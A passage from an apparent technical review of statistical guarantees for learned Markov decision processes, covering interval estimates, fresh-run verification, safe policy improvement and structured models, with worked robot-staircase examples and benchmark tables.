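| Bandit | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| Unfavourable betting | 0 to 7 coins |
| Chain | −10,000 to 60,000 steps |

On the aircraft, the grid and the favourable game, any average overestimate must have been small. The main text shows the errors for the bandit and both betting games, and attributes the positive ones to point estimates. Exceptions among the interval methods are therefore most likely on the chain. The scale of the chain's plot includes large errors of both signs, so some forecasts were badly misleading whichever way the plot counts costs, though some of these may come from point estimates.

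LUI's early mistakes could produce such errors. If the lower end of the interval for an action is 0.167 and the true probability is 0.05, the predicted probability of passing that state is more than three times the true value.

The solver is another possible cause. Under LUI's initial intervals, the exact worst-case expected number of steps in the chain is about 10¹¹⁶. Value iteration that starts from zero adds at most one step per sweep, so no computer could run enough sweeps to get close. If the solver stops after 10,000 sweeps, its estimate is at most 10,000 steps. A policy that truly takes 24,000 steps on average would then look better than it is, even with correct intervals.

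Averages can also hide runs in which the forecast is too high. Suppose LUI has tried the bandit's best action 10,000 times and the results are entered as one batch. The lower end of the interval is k/10,010, where k is the number of successes. On average this is 0.001 below the true success probability of 0.99, so a plot of the average error would make the method look conservative. But the random variation between runs is just as large, and the forecast is too high in about one run in six. After a million tries, the average error is still negative, at −0.00001, but the forecast is too high in almost half of the runs.

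These overestimates are tiny, but they matter if the forecast is supposed to be a bound. The 95% confidence interval in the plots describes the uncertainty of the average, so it doesn't show what share of runs had a forecast that was too high.

A direct test would be to count the runs with an overestimate. The program of Suilen and colleagues saves the results for each random seed separately, so anyone who reruns it could do this. Even if none of 100 runs had an overestimate, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Confirming the 1% error rate that the PAC intervals guarantee would take about 300 runs with no overestimates, at the same confidence level.

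Suilen and colleagues also tried six strength settings for LUI on the grid, from [5, 15] to [40, 50], and found little difference in performance. They conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to small changes in the prior. This holds for the choice of policy, but they didn't test the forecast, which depends directly on the strength. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, the lower end of the interval is about 0.70 if the upper strength is 15 and 0.53 if it is 50. For the five-step staircase, the forecasts would be about 0.16 and 0.04.

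### When the environment changes

The statistical guarantees described so far assume that the true MDP stays the same. Suilen and colleagues also tested what happens when it changes. In the chain, they swapped the probabilities after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories, so that the best action became the worst and vice versa. In the betting game, they switched from the favourable version to the unfavourable one. They left out the PAC intervals because Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee for data from a mixture of two environments.

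Ordinary LUI adapts slowly to a late change because its strength grows with every observation. If an action has moved the agent forward in 95% of 10,000 attempts and now does so 5% of the time, the estimate takes about 10,000 more attempts to fall to one half. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength. With a cap of [20, 30], 20 to 30 new attempts are enough, however much old data there is. They also tested a cap of [200, 300] and no cap, and LUI adapted faster the lower the cap was.

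The agent also has to detect the change. Suppose it has learned that the three actions in a state move it forward with probability 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. After the swap, the first action starts to fail and its estimate drops, so an optimistic agent switches to the 0.5 action, which hasn't changed. It never retries the third action, which is now the best, because its estimate for that action, based on old data, is still about 0.05. If the agent stays with the 0.5 action in every state, it needs about a billion steps on average to reach the end.

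For this reason, in one version of the experiment, the agent follows its optimistic policy only 80% of the time and otherwise picks another action at random. In the chain, each of the two other actions has a 10% chance at every step. Suilen and colleagues also ran the experiment without this randomness and concluded that the agent needs it, especially on the chain.

On the chain, only LUI found optimal policies both before and after the change. The cap can't fully explain this, because Suilen and colleagues capped the priors of the point estimates and UCRL2 in a similar way. UCRL2 needed 100,000 trajectories to learn even the unchanged chain, so it could not have learned the first environment before most of the swaps. It is less clear why the point estimates failed. A point estimate has no optimistic bound that could lead the agent to try a rarely chosen action, but the experiment doesn't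 isolate this effect.

The plots for this experiment show how well the policies performed, but not how accurate their forecasts were. Just after the swap, no forecast based on past data can be right. For a policy already well fitted to the chain, the forecast is still about 68 steps, but the true number has jumped to about 6 × 10³⁷.

The cap also makes forecasts less reliable once the environment has stopped changing. If the staircase robot's model has a cap of [20, 30] and updates after every attempt, old observations keep losing weight, so the estimate for each step never stops fluctuating. Under the published update rule, the estimate's standard deviation stays at about 0.06 for a true probability of 0.8. But the interval shrinks by about 5% with every attempt and soon becomes too narrow to cover these fluctuations, so the forecast is too high much of the time.

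Suilen (2025), in *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, reworks the method for changing environments and adds a sliding window that discards old data.

### Checking a forecast with fresh runs

An owner who doesn't know the true MDP can still check the forecast for a finished policy:

1. Stop learning and freeze the policy.
2. Decide how many fresh runs to make and how much risk of error to accept.
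3. Run the policy that many times and count the successes.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the success probability and compare it with the forecast.

With k runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

observed success rate − √( ln(1/δ) / (2k) ).

For δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.05, this takes 600 runs. If the staircase robot reaches the top in 197 of them, the owner can be 95% confident that the robot's success probability is at least 0.278.

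The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the environment, so the grid, with its 1,450 transitions, needs 600 runs, as many as the staircase. The check doesn't use the learned model, so it works equally well for a policy from LUI, from point estimates or from guesswork. The runs have to be fresh to avoid the selection effect, as in the mail-order study by Mannor and colleagues.

How many runs the owner needs depends on how close the forecast is to the truth. The table gives the number at which Hoeffding's lower bound reaches the forecast, if the observed success rate equals the true 0.328:

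| Source of the forecast | Forecast | Fresh runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, 100 attempts per step | 0.075 | about 24 |
| LUI, 100 attempts per step | 0.203 | about 100 |
| LUI, 1,000 attempts per step | 0.312 | about 5,900 |
| LUI, 10,000 attempts per step | 0.326 | about 560,000 |

Fresh runs complement LUI well when data are scarce. After 100 attempts per step, about 100 fresh runs can back up LUI's forecast with a guarantee that LUI itself lacks. Fresh runs also easily expose an inflated forecast. If the plug-in method predicts 0.5 and the robot succeeds in 33 of 100 runs, the one-sided upper bound on its success probability is 0.45, which refutes the forecast. A forecast very close to the truth is hard to confirm, but the owner can use the lower bound from the fresh runs instead.

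Hoeffding's inequality is simple but requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. To estimate a probability to within ±0.01 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701. The difference is largest for policies that almost always succeed. If all 600 runs succeed, the one-sided lower bound is 0.95 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.995 with Clopper-Pearson.

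Budde and colleagues also found that many tools use unsound methods, which are wrong more often than their stated error rate allows. Three of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs use an unsound method by default. One is PRISM, on which Suilen and colleagues built their program. Its default method is based on the normal approximation, which can fail badly when there are few runs or the probability is close to 0 or 1.

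The owner also can't keep running the robot until the interval is narrow enough. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, so a lucky streak narrows the interval and ends the test before the luck runs out. Budde and colleagues suggest a sound two-stage alternative. The owner first spends part of δ on a small pilot test that gives a rough range for the success probability. She then uses the rest of δ to calculate how many runs she needs in the worst case within that range. If she only wants to know whether the success probability is above a threshold, she may need fewer runs with a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every run. However, the result may be wrong when the true probability is very close to the threshold.

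Some runs may never end, for example if a robot keeps pushing a jammed door. The owner can stop a run after a fixed time and count it as a failure. This can only lower the measured success rate, so the bound remains valid when the goal is to maximise the chance of success.

**Rewards with a known range.** In the betting game, a player can end with 0 to 70 coins. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but its margin is 70 times as large as for a probability. Budde and colleagues instead recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds how far the observed distribution of rewards can be from the true one. To get a lower bound on the average, the owner replaces the top √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) share of the results with the lowest possible reward. For an upper bound, she replaces the bottom share of the same size with the highest possible reward.

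Suppose a player who never bets finishes 600 games, all with 10 coins. At 95% confidence, the share to replace is 5.5%:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| DKW | 9.4 | 13.3 |

The DKW interval is half as wide, which Budde and colleagues prove is the greatest possible improvement. It is never wider than Hoeffding's.

**Unbounded costs.** A run in the chain can take any number of steps, so a sample can miss rare runs long enough to dominate the average. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a rare, large reward accounts for the whole average. With 500 runs, the usual 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event at least once in 500 runs.

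Without further knowledge, one can compute only a lower bound on such an average. The DKW method gives one that approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. But an owner who wants to keep costs down needs an upper bound. Budde and colleagues prove that one exists if she knows limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward per state. Their formula is useless in practice, because for the 30-state chain one would have to consider runs of more than 10³⁹ steps.

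She can avoid the problem by estimating the probability of reaching the end within 200 steps instead. This is an ordinary success probability, so 600 runs are enough for a margin of 0.05. She can also bound the average cost by stopping every run after a fixed number of steps, but the average then excludes any later costs.

In the medical and agricultural settings that Petrik and Russel consider, fresh runs may be unavailable, leaving only a forecast from existing data. When the owner can run tests, each one counts toward the total error probability she allows. To be able to test up to ten policies in case the first fails, she can allow each test an error probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, which raises the number of runs per test from 600 to 1,060.

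## Tighter promises from the same trajectories (2023 to 2025)

When the owner of the staircase robot cannot collect more runs, she has to get a better forecast from the ones she has. With 100 attempts at each way of climbing each step, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a success probability of only 0.075, although the true probability is 0.328. LUI's forecast of 0.203 is closer but has no guarantee. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer and colleagues try to raise the guaranteed forecast without more data. They replace Hoeffding's inequality with intervals designed for counts, and they use the known layout of the MDP to divide the error budget among fewer probabilities.

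### Intervals designed for counts

Hoeffding's half-width is the same whether 50 or 98 of 100 attempts succeed. The Clopper-Pearson interval instead depends on the count, because it uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. If k of n attempts succeed and the interval may miss the true probability with a chance of at most δ, its ends are:

- **Lower end:** the success probability at which k or more successes would have a chance of exactly δ/2 (or 0 if k = 0).
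- **Upper end:** the success probability at which k or fewer successes would have a chance of exactly δ/2 (or 1 if k = n).

Suppose 98 of 100 attempts succeed and δ = 0.05. The lower end of the interval is 0.930, because with that success probability the chance of 98 or more successes is 2.5%, or δ/2. The lower end exceeds the true probability only if the chance of getting a count at least as high as the observed one was below δ/2. The same argument applies to the upper end, so the interval misses the true probability with a chance of at most δ, whatever its value.

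The Wilson score interval uses a normal approximation instead. It contains every p for which the observed frequency is within z standard errors of p, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The version with continuity correction allows an extra half an observation, because counts are whole numbers. It contains every p with

|k/n − p| ≤ z·√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/(2n).

At 95% confidence, the three methods give these intervals:

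| Method | 98 of 100 | Width | 50 of 100 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | [0.844, 1] | 0.156 | [0.364, 0.636] | 0.272 |
| Wilson with correction | [0.923, 0.997] | 0.074 | [0.399, 0.601] | 0.202 |
| Clopper-Pearson | [0.930, 0.998] | 0.068 | [0.398, 0.602] | 0.203 |

If 98% of attempts succeed, Hoeffding's inequality would need more than 700 attempts to give an interval whose lower end reaches 0.930. The corrected Wilson interval is slightly narrower than Clopper-Pearson when about half the attempts succeed, and slightly wider when almost all or almost none do.

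The corrected Wilson interval improves least on Hoeffding's inequality when the success rate is one half. For narrow intervals at that rate, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2·ln(2/δ)/z² times as many attempts. This factor is 1.92 for δ = 0.05, 1.37 for δ = 0.0005 and 1.21 for δ = 0.000001. In a large MDP, each transition gets a tiny share of the error budget, so the worst-case saving is modest.

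The saving is much larger when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. On the staircase with 50 easy steps, each with success probability 0.978, Hoeffding's inequality gave a forecast of about 0.10 after 10,000 attempts at each way of climbing each step. Clopper-Pearson intervals raise the forecast to about 0.23 with the same data and error budget, compared with a true value of 0.328.

Other inequalities, such as Bennett's and Bernstein's, can also give tighter bounds when the variance is low, but the owner doesn't know the variance. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that if she uses the largest possible value, 1/4, Bennett's inequality beats Hoeffding's only for δ above about 0.69, which is too large to be useful in practice.

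### Why average coverage is not enough

The coverage of an interval method is the probability that its interval contains the true value. Many popular methods reach the stated coverage only on average over all possible values of p. They include the textbook (Wald) interval, the Wilson interval without correction and the Agresti-Coull interval.

Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.999. The robot has a 90% chance of never failing in 100 attempts. The Wald interval is the observed frequency plus or minus z estimated standard errors, and after 100 successes the estimated standard error is zero. The interval then contains only the number 1, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true probability at least 90% of the time.

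The uncorrected Wilson interval is better but can still fall short of its nominal coverage. If a step fails with probability 0.0017, the 95% interval after 100 attempts contains the true value only 84% of the time. Such small probabilities are common in engineered systems, where most actions usually work. Good coverage at other values of p doesn't help for a robot with this one, and the union bound requires every interval to stay within its share of the total allowed error probability.

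The continuity correction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In their 2024 preprint, Meggendorfer and two colleagues present the corrected Wilson interval as having sufficient coverage for every p. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, class it as unsound because its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1.

A learned MDP needs high confidence levels. Suppose each push on the jammed door opens it with probability 0.00015, and the interval for this probability is allowed to miss it at most 0.05% of the time. In 100 pushes, the door has about a 1.5% chance of opening at least once. A single opening puts the lower end of the corrected Wilson interval at 0.00019, above the true probability, so the interval misses about 30 times as often as allowed. After one opening, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval would be only 0.0000025.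 If success depends on the door opening, the Wilson interval's error can make the forecast too high.

Bayesian intervals don't solve this problem either unless the owner can justify a prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid them because they see no way to justify one for a general system when the agent knows only its layout. For an owner who needs a guarantee, Clopper-Pearson is the safest of these methods, and it needs almost no more data than the corrected Wilson interval.

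All these guarantees apply to a fixed dataset that the owner analyses once. (Intervals that stay valid when she checks them repeatedly need a different construction.)

### Spending the error budget where it matters

The staircase with two ways of climbing has 20 unknown transitions, and so far each has had its own interval and a twentieth of the error budget. Half of these intervals are unnecessary, because an action with two successors needs only one estimate. If a climb succeeds with probability between 0.64 and 0.91, it fails with probability between 0.09 and 0.36, and the second interval is correct whenever the first is.

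With 80 successes in 100 attempts everywhere and a total error budget of 0.01, the forecast improves as follows:

| Method | Number of estimates | Lower end for each step | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 20 | 0.596 | 0.075 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 20 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 10 | 0.644 | 0.110 |

Hoeffding's inequality with 20 estimates would need about 170 attempts instead of 100 to guarantee 0.110.

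This saving doesn't extend directly to three successors. If the owner knows the first two probabilities to within c, she can infer the third only to within 2c, because the two errors can add up. She may be better off estimating all three.

A smaller improvement is possible because the outcomes of different actions are independent, so the probabilities that their estimates are correct can be multiplied. For a total error probability δ and m actions, each action can have an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), which is slightly more than the δ/m that the union bound allows. For δ = 0.01 and m = 10, this is 0.0010045 instead of 0.001. An owner who keeps the union bound gets a guarantee that is almost as tight, and she doesn't have to worry about whether luck at one step affected the number of attempts at another.

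**Transitions that cannot affect the goal.** Some transitions need no estimate. For example, if the robot can push the jammed door forever, the probability that a push opens it doesn't matter. What happens after a fall doesn't matter either. A program can find such cases from the layout alone.

The program can also ignore the probabilities inside an end component, a loop that the agent can stay in indefinitely. All states in the loop have the same value, so only the transitions that lead out of it matter. The program can also ignore the probabilities of an action that is certain to lead into such a loop.

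These savings depend on the goal. If the owner wants to know how long a delivery will take, she needs to know how often the door opens. The savings also depend on knowing the support, since the door might never open.

**Merged fragments.** The owner can also estimate the overall effect of several steps instead of the effect of each step. Suppose the robot has only one way to climb, and of 100 runs, 80 get past the first step, 64 the second, 51 the third, 41 the fourth and 33 the fifth. With a separate Clopper-Pearson interval for each step and a total error budget of 0.01, the forecast is 0.083. If she merges the steps and records only that 33 of 100 runs reached the top, the forecast is 0.215, because she no longer has to assume the worst at all five steps at once.

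Merging is less attractive when the fragment contains decisions. With two speeds at each step, the owner would need 32 estimates instead of 10. Meggendorfer and colleagues propose merging a fragment only if doing so reduces the number of probabilities to estimate.

Even then, merging can be a mistake if the fragment contains loops that take a long time to leave. Thousands of steps inside the fragment might produce only one observation of how the agent left it, whereas separate estimates would use every step. Fragments without loops don't have this problem.

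### How much data the savings replace

Meggendorfer and colleagues first calculated how many samples each method needs in the worst case to estimate every relevant probability to a given precision. They used 26 versions of nine benchmark problems, including network protocols, a Mars rover and a Pac-Man game. The table shows by what factor each change reduces the number of samples, compared with Hoeffding intervals that share the error budget equally among all transitions:

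| Change | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Wilson intervals | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One estimate for two successors | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Independence | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merged chains of states | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All general improvements together | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| The same, without transitions irrelevant to the goal | 1.60 | 91 | 1,579 |

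Ignoring the probabilities inside end components helped only on the Mars rover, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, because the other models have no end components with more than one state.

The average of 91 in the last row is misleading. One version of the Pac-Man model, with a factor of 1,579, accounts for two-thirds of it, and the median is only about 5. In the consensus protocol, where several processes try to agree on a value, leaving out irrelevant transitions saves almost nothing because almost every transition affects the result.

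The second experiment used simulated runs. For each model, Meggendorfer and colleagues collected a set of runs with randomly chosen actions and computed an interval for the best achievable probability with the old method. They then applied all their improvements to a growing part of the same data until the interval was at least as narrow:

| Model | Width of the interval | Runs, old method | Runs, improved | Factor |
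|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 0.34 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 |
| Network collisions (CSMA) | 0.11 | 9,240 | 637 | 15 |
| FireWire with deadline | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |
| Mars rover | 0.56 | 77,400 | 41,662 | 2 |
| Pac-Man | 0.17 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 |
| Wireless network | 0.72 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14 |
| Wireless network with deadline | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |
| Address selection (Zeroconf) | 0.07 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 |
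| Zeroconf with deadline | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |

The two Zeroconf models, in which devices choose network addresses, are the basis for the claim in the 2025 conference version that the improvements save up to two orders of magnitude. They also give the most useful results, because their intervals are narrow. On the wireless network with a deadline, the improved method needs only a fourteenth of the runs, but the interval is 0.91 wide, so it gives almost no information about the true probability.

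The worst-case calculation predicted these results poorly. For the FireWire model, it predicted a factor of about 100, but the actual factor was 2. For the wireless network, it predicted about 4, but the actual factor was 14. Most uncertain actions in the wireless network have 16 equally likely successors, each with a probability far from one half, which makes Hoeffding's inequality especially loose. The calculation also does not account for how often the runs visit each state or how errors multiply along a path.

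Two details weaken the experiment as evidence for better guaranteed forecasts. The improved method used corrected Wilson intervals, whose coverage can be too low. Clopper-Pearson intervals would probably have given similar factors, since the two types of interval needed almost the same amount of data in the worst-case calculation. The researchers also kept adding runs until the interval was narrow enough, and the guarantee for a fixed dataset doesn't cover an interval selected this way.

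### Improving on the policy that collected the data

Sometimes an owner has only the records of an old policy and can't try anything new. Safe policy improvement uses these records to find a policy that is unlikely to be worse than the old one. For an old policy π_b, a new policy π, an allowed loss ζ and an error probability δ, the aim is that

V(π, P*) ≥ V(π_b, P*) − ζ

with probability at least 1 − δ.

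A standard method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). It estimates an ordinary MDP from the observed frequencies and looks for the best policy in it, but it may change the old policy only where there is enough data:

1. Count how often the records contain each action in each state.
2. Wherever this count is no higher than a threshold N, keep the old policy's probability of choosing that action.
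3. Optimise the remaining choices on the estimated MDP.

The threshold determines how large the allowed loss ζ must be. For discounted rewards, the usual formula is

N = 32·V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S|/δ),

where V is the largest absolute value a policy can have and γ is the discount factor. As in MBIE's sets, the term 2^|S| makes the required data grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. It allows for the possibility that an action can lead to every state.

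*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by splitting every action into a series of steps with two possible outcomes each. Suppose an action led to states A, B and C in 50, 30 and 20 of 100 attempts. The first step leads to A with an estimated probability of 0.5. If it doesn't, the second step leads to B with an estimated probability of 30/50 = 0.6, and otherwise to C. The action therefore still leads to B with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

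Each question becomes an extra state with no reward, no discounting and only one available action. The transformation preserves the value of every policy and adds no information to the data. It is needed only for the proof, so the owner can run SPIBB as usual with a lower threshold.

Every action now has at most two successors, but there can be up to |S|²|A| states. The new formula is

N = 32·V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(8·|S|²·|A|²/δ),

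which grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Questions with three possible answers would give the same bound, and more answers would make it worse. Wienhöft and colleagues chose two because they could then tighten the bound further with a beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a single probability. This second bound assumes a uniform prior, so strictly speaking its guarantee is Bayesian.

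The proof accounts only for the 100 attempts at the original action, although the second question in the example has only 50 observations. Because the proof has no term for the additional error in later answers, the bound is less secure for actions with more than two successors.

For 100 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the old formula requires about 100 million observations of an action before SPIBB may change how often the policy chooses it. The new formula requires 21 million, and the beta bound about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues describe the reduction from the old formula to the new one as tenfold at around 100 states, but it is about fivefold there and reaches tenfold only at about 250 states.

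Knowing the support can reduce the number of observations needed by as much as the transformation does. If the owner knows that no action has more than four successors, she can replace 2^|S| with 2⁴ in the old formula, and she then needs about 15 million observations.

Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that even their improved thresholds are infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they therefore chose a much lower threshold for standard SPIBB, computed the ζ it implies, and used their own formulas to find the thresholds that give the same ζ. They tested the three thresholds on two 25-state problems, Gridworld and Wet Chicken, and on a 376-state problem called Resource Gathering. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times for each dataset size and measured average performance over all runs, the worst 10%, and the worst 1%.

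The lower thresholds led to good policies with less data on all three problems. On Gridworld, SPIBB with the beta bound started to improve on the old policy with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. Planning on the estimated MDP without any protection was unreliable, and for several dataset sizes its worst runs performed far worse than the old policy.

These results show that SPIBB can work well with a low threshold, but the formal guarantee does little to explain this. For a model with 25 states, four actions and the other settings as above, a threshold of 100 gives an allowed loss of more than 50 under the old formula and about 40 under the new one. When V = 1, no policy can be more than 2 worse than another, so neither guarantee rules out any possible loss. The threshold is then just a setting, which a user could have lowered without the new theory.

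### "No worse than before" and "at least this much"

Safe policy improvement compares two policies, whereas a robust value forecasts the performance of one. SPIBB's guarantee does not make its forecast conservative, because SPIBB chooses the new policy on the estimated MDP and the value it computes there can be inflated like any plug-in forecast.

Intervals can show that a new policy is better than the old one even when the new policy's robust value is low. Suppose the old policy climbs every step slowly, and the owner knows only that each slow climb succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.92. Separate tests of quick climbs at step 3 give an interval of [0.93, 0.99]. If the robot climbs step 3 quickly and the other four steps slowly, its robust value is 0.65⁴ × 0.93 ≈ 0.166, about half the old policy's observed success rate of 33 in 100 runs. The new policy is still better if the intervals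 are correct, because a quick climb at step 3 succeeds with probability at least 0.93 and a slow one with at most 0.92. The uncertainty about the other four steps affects both policies equally.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) turns this idea into a planning method. It considers the difference in value between a new policy and the old one in each allowed model, and chooses the policy whose smallest difference is largest:

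max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ V(π, P) − V(π_b, P) ].

This number is never negative, because the planner can always keep the old policy and get a difference of zero. So if P* lies in 𝒫, the chosen policy is no worse than the old one. But the planner may keep the old policy even when a better one exists. The problem also can't be solved state by state, as an ordinary robust MDP can, because the worst case must be taken over a single model shared by both policies.

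The owner can't tell from a guarantee of improvement how well the new policy will do. If the old policy succeeds only 10% of the time, a policy that is no worse may still be useless. But she often has complete runs of the old policy, and because she didn't use them to choose it, she can use them to bound its value without a selection effect. In the example, 33 successes in 100 runs give a lower bound of 0.215 on its probability of success, with 99% confidence. If the intervals for the steps are also correct with 99% probability, the same bound holds for the new policy with 98% confidence, because the new policy is no worse. This bound is higher than the new policy's robust value of 0.166.

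## Using structure shared between transitions and environments (2024 to 2026)

The methods so far learn about each uncertain action separately, so they don't use the robot's attempts at the first step of the staircase to learn about the second. But if all five steps are identical and the robot falls only when its motor slips, the motor's reliability, a single unknown number, determines the success probability on every step. Learning a separate interval for each step wastes this knowledge, because each interval uses only a fifth of the data and takes up its own share of the error budget.

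A group at the University of Oxford has developed three methods that use structure shared between transitions and environments. They give tighter guaranteed forecasts from the same data, but require the owner to know more about the environment than which transitions are possible.

### Pooling equal probabilities

All three methods can use an older technique called parameter tying. If the owner knows that several transitions have the same probability, she adds up their counts and computes a single interval for all of them.

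Suppose slow climbs have the same chance of success on every step, and quick climbs do too, though the two chances may differ. The owner can then pool her data across steps. If she made 100 attempts at each way of climbing each step and 80 succeeded, she has 400 successes in 500 slow attempts and the same for quick ones. She needs only two estimates instead of ten, so each gets a larger share of the total error budget of 0.01. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval rises from 0.644 to 0.745, and the forecast for the staircase rises from 0.110 to 0.230. With separate intervals, she would need nearly 700 attempts at each way of climbing each step to guarantee the same forecast.

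The forecast can be too high if the steps are not identical. Suppose the robot succeeds on four steps with probability 0.95 and on a worn fifth step with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.8, so the pooled data look the same and the forecast remains 0.230, but the true probability of reaching the top is 0.163. More data would increase the error, because the pooled forecast would approach 0.8⁵, or 0.328.

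### Forecasts for environments the agent has never seen

A manufacturer who sells the robot for use in many buildings may find that the stairs in the next building are more slippery than any she has tested. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) models this with a parametric MDP, whose transition probabilities depend on parameters θ such as slipperiness. Each environment has its own θ, drawn at random from an unknown distribution.

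The manufacturer doesn't know how much buildings differ, and even for a building she has tested, she can only estimate the robot's success probability from a limited number of runs.

For a policy π and a promised value J, the risk is the share of environments in which the policy does worse than promised:

r(π, J) = Pr[ V(π, P_θ) < J ].

The manufacturer wants a promise J and a limit ε such that r(π, J) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − η. The method has four steps:

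1. Sample some environments and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Learn a policy from the training set.
3. In each verification environment, collect trajectories, learn an interval MDP and compute the policy's robust value.
4. Promise the lowest of these robust values.

Suppose first that the manufacturer could measure the true success probability exactly in each of 300 randomly chosen verification buildings. The chance that these include none of the 1.5% of all buildings with the lowest success probabilities is 0.985³⁰⁰, or about 1%. So she can be 99% confident that at most about 1.5% of all buildings are worse than the worst of her 300. This is a simple case of scenario optimisation, which uses the most restrictive of the sampled cases to draw conclusions about unseen ones.

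In practice, she has only a lower bound for each building. Schnitzer and colleagues allow each bound to be wrong with probability 0.0001. The probability that all 300 are right is then only 97%, too low for a 99% guarantee, so they allow a few bounds to be wrong.

At most one bound is wrong with probability 99.956%. The promise is then no higher than the second-worst true value among the 300 buildings, so the manufacturer must limit the share of all buildings that are worse than the second-worst in her sample. The chance that more than one bound is wrong takes up 0.044 percentage points of her permitted 1% error, and the remaining 0.956% gives a limit of 2.2%. The limit reported in the experiments is slightly looser, at 2.7%, about what the same formula gives if two bounds may be wrong.

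The experiments used 300 training environments and, except for the FireWire network protocol, 300 verification environments, with up to a million trajectories in each. Schnitzer and colleagues then measured how often the policy fell short of its promise in 1,000 fresh environments:

| Model | Goal | Worst true value in the sample | Promised value | Limit on the risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
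| Drone | maximise | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft | maximise | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Remote-controlled vehicle | maximise | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game | maximise | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| FireWire (150 environments) | minimise | 0.1946 | 0.1967 | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Chain | minimise | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The promised values are very close to the worst true values, so with this much data the inner layer of uncertainty makes the promises only slightly more conservative. The observed risk is also close to the expected 1/301, or 0.3%, which is the probability that a new environment is the worst of 301. The limit on the risk is higher because the 300 sampled environments might be unusually easy.

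A manufacturer who accepts more risk can promise better performance by ignoring the environments with the lowest robust values. Discarding the five lowest values raises the limit on the risk to 5.2%, and discarding the ten lowest raises it to 7.5%. She should decide how many to discard before she sees the values, or divide the permitted error among the promises she compares.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that the experiments satisfied by design. The sampled environments must come from the same distribution as future ones, so a manufacturer who tests only in well-kept buildings has no guarantee for other buildings. Each interval MDP must also contain its true MDP with the stated probability. Schnitzer and colleagues use corrected Wilson intervals, whose coverage can be too low for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

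The theorem covers any policy chosen without looking at the verification set, even a bad one. Schnitzer and colleagues compared two ways of learning a policy. The first merges the training environments into a single interval MDP, with intervals wide enough to cover all of them, and computes its robust policy. The second uses reinforcement learning to improve performance in the worst training environment. On the vehicle model, the policy from reinforcement learning succeeds with probability 0.0002 in the worst environment. The guaranteed probability was also 0.0002, which is accurate but too low to be useful.

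On the chain, reinforcement learning did much better than planning on the merged intervals, with a worst case of 127 steps compared with 485. The agent has to advance six times in a row. One action advances with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and p varies widely between environments. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin advances with probability 1/2 whatever p is, and needs 126 steps on average. The learned policy was therefore probably close to a coin toss, which planning on the merged intervals can't produce.

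### Learning component by component

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) returns to a single environment, this time with several components. Each state of a factored MDP lists the condition of every component. Given the current state and action, the components change independently, so the probability of a joint transition is the product of the components' transition probabilities.

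One of their examples is a ring of ten computers. The chance that a computer fails depends only on whether it and its two neighbours are running or down. That gives eight combinations per computer and 80 for the whole ring, not counting repairs. The ordinary "flat" model of the same network has 9.3 million transitions.

The learner keeps one set of counts for each component and combination and computes Clopper-Pearson intervals from them. It divides the error budget among the component probabilities, so the robust value is conservative with the stated probability, as in an ordinary interval MDP. Schnitzer and colleagues call this an anytime guarantee, but it holds only for a single look at the data because they don't divide the budget over time.

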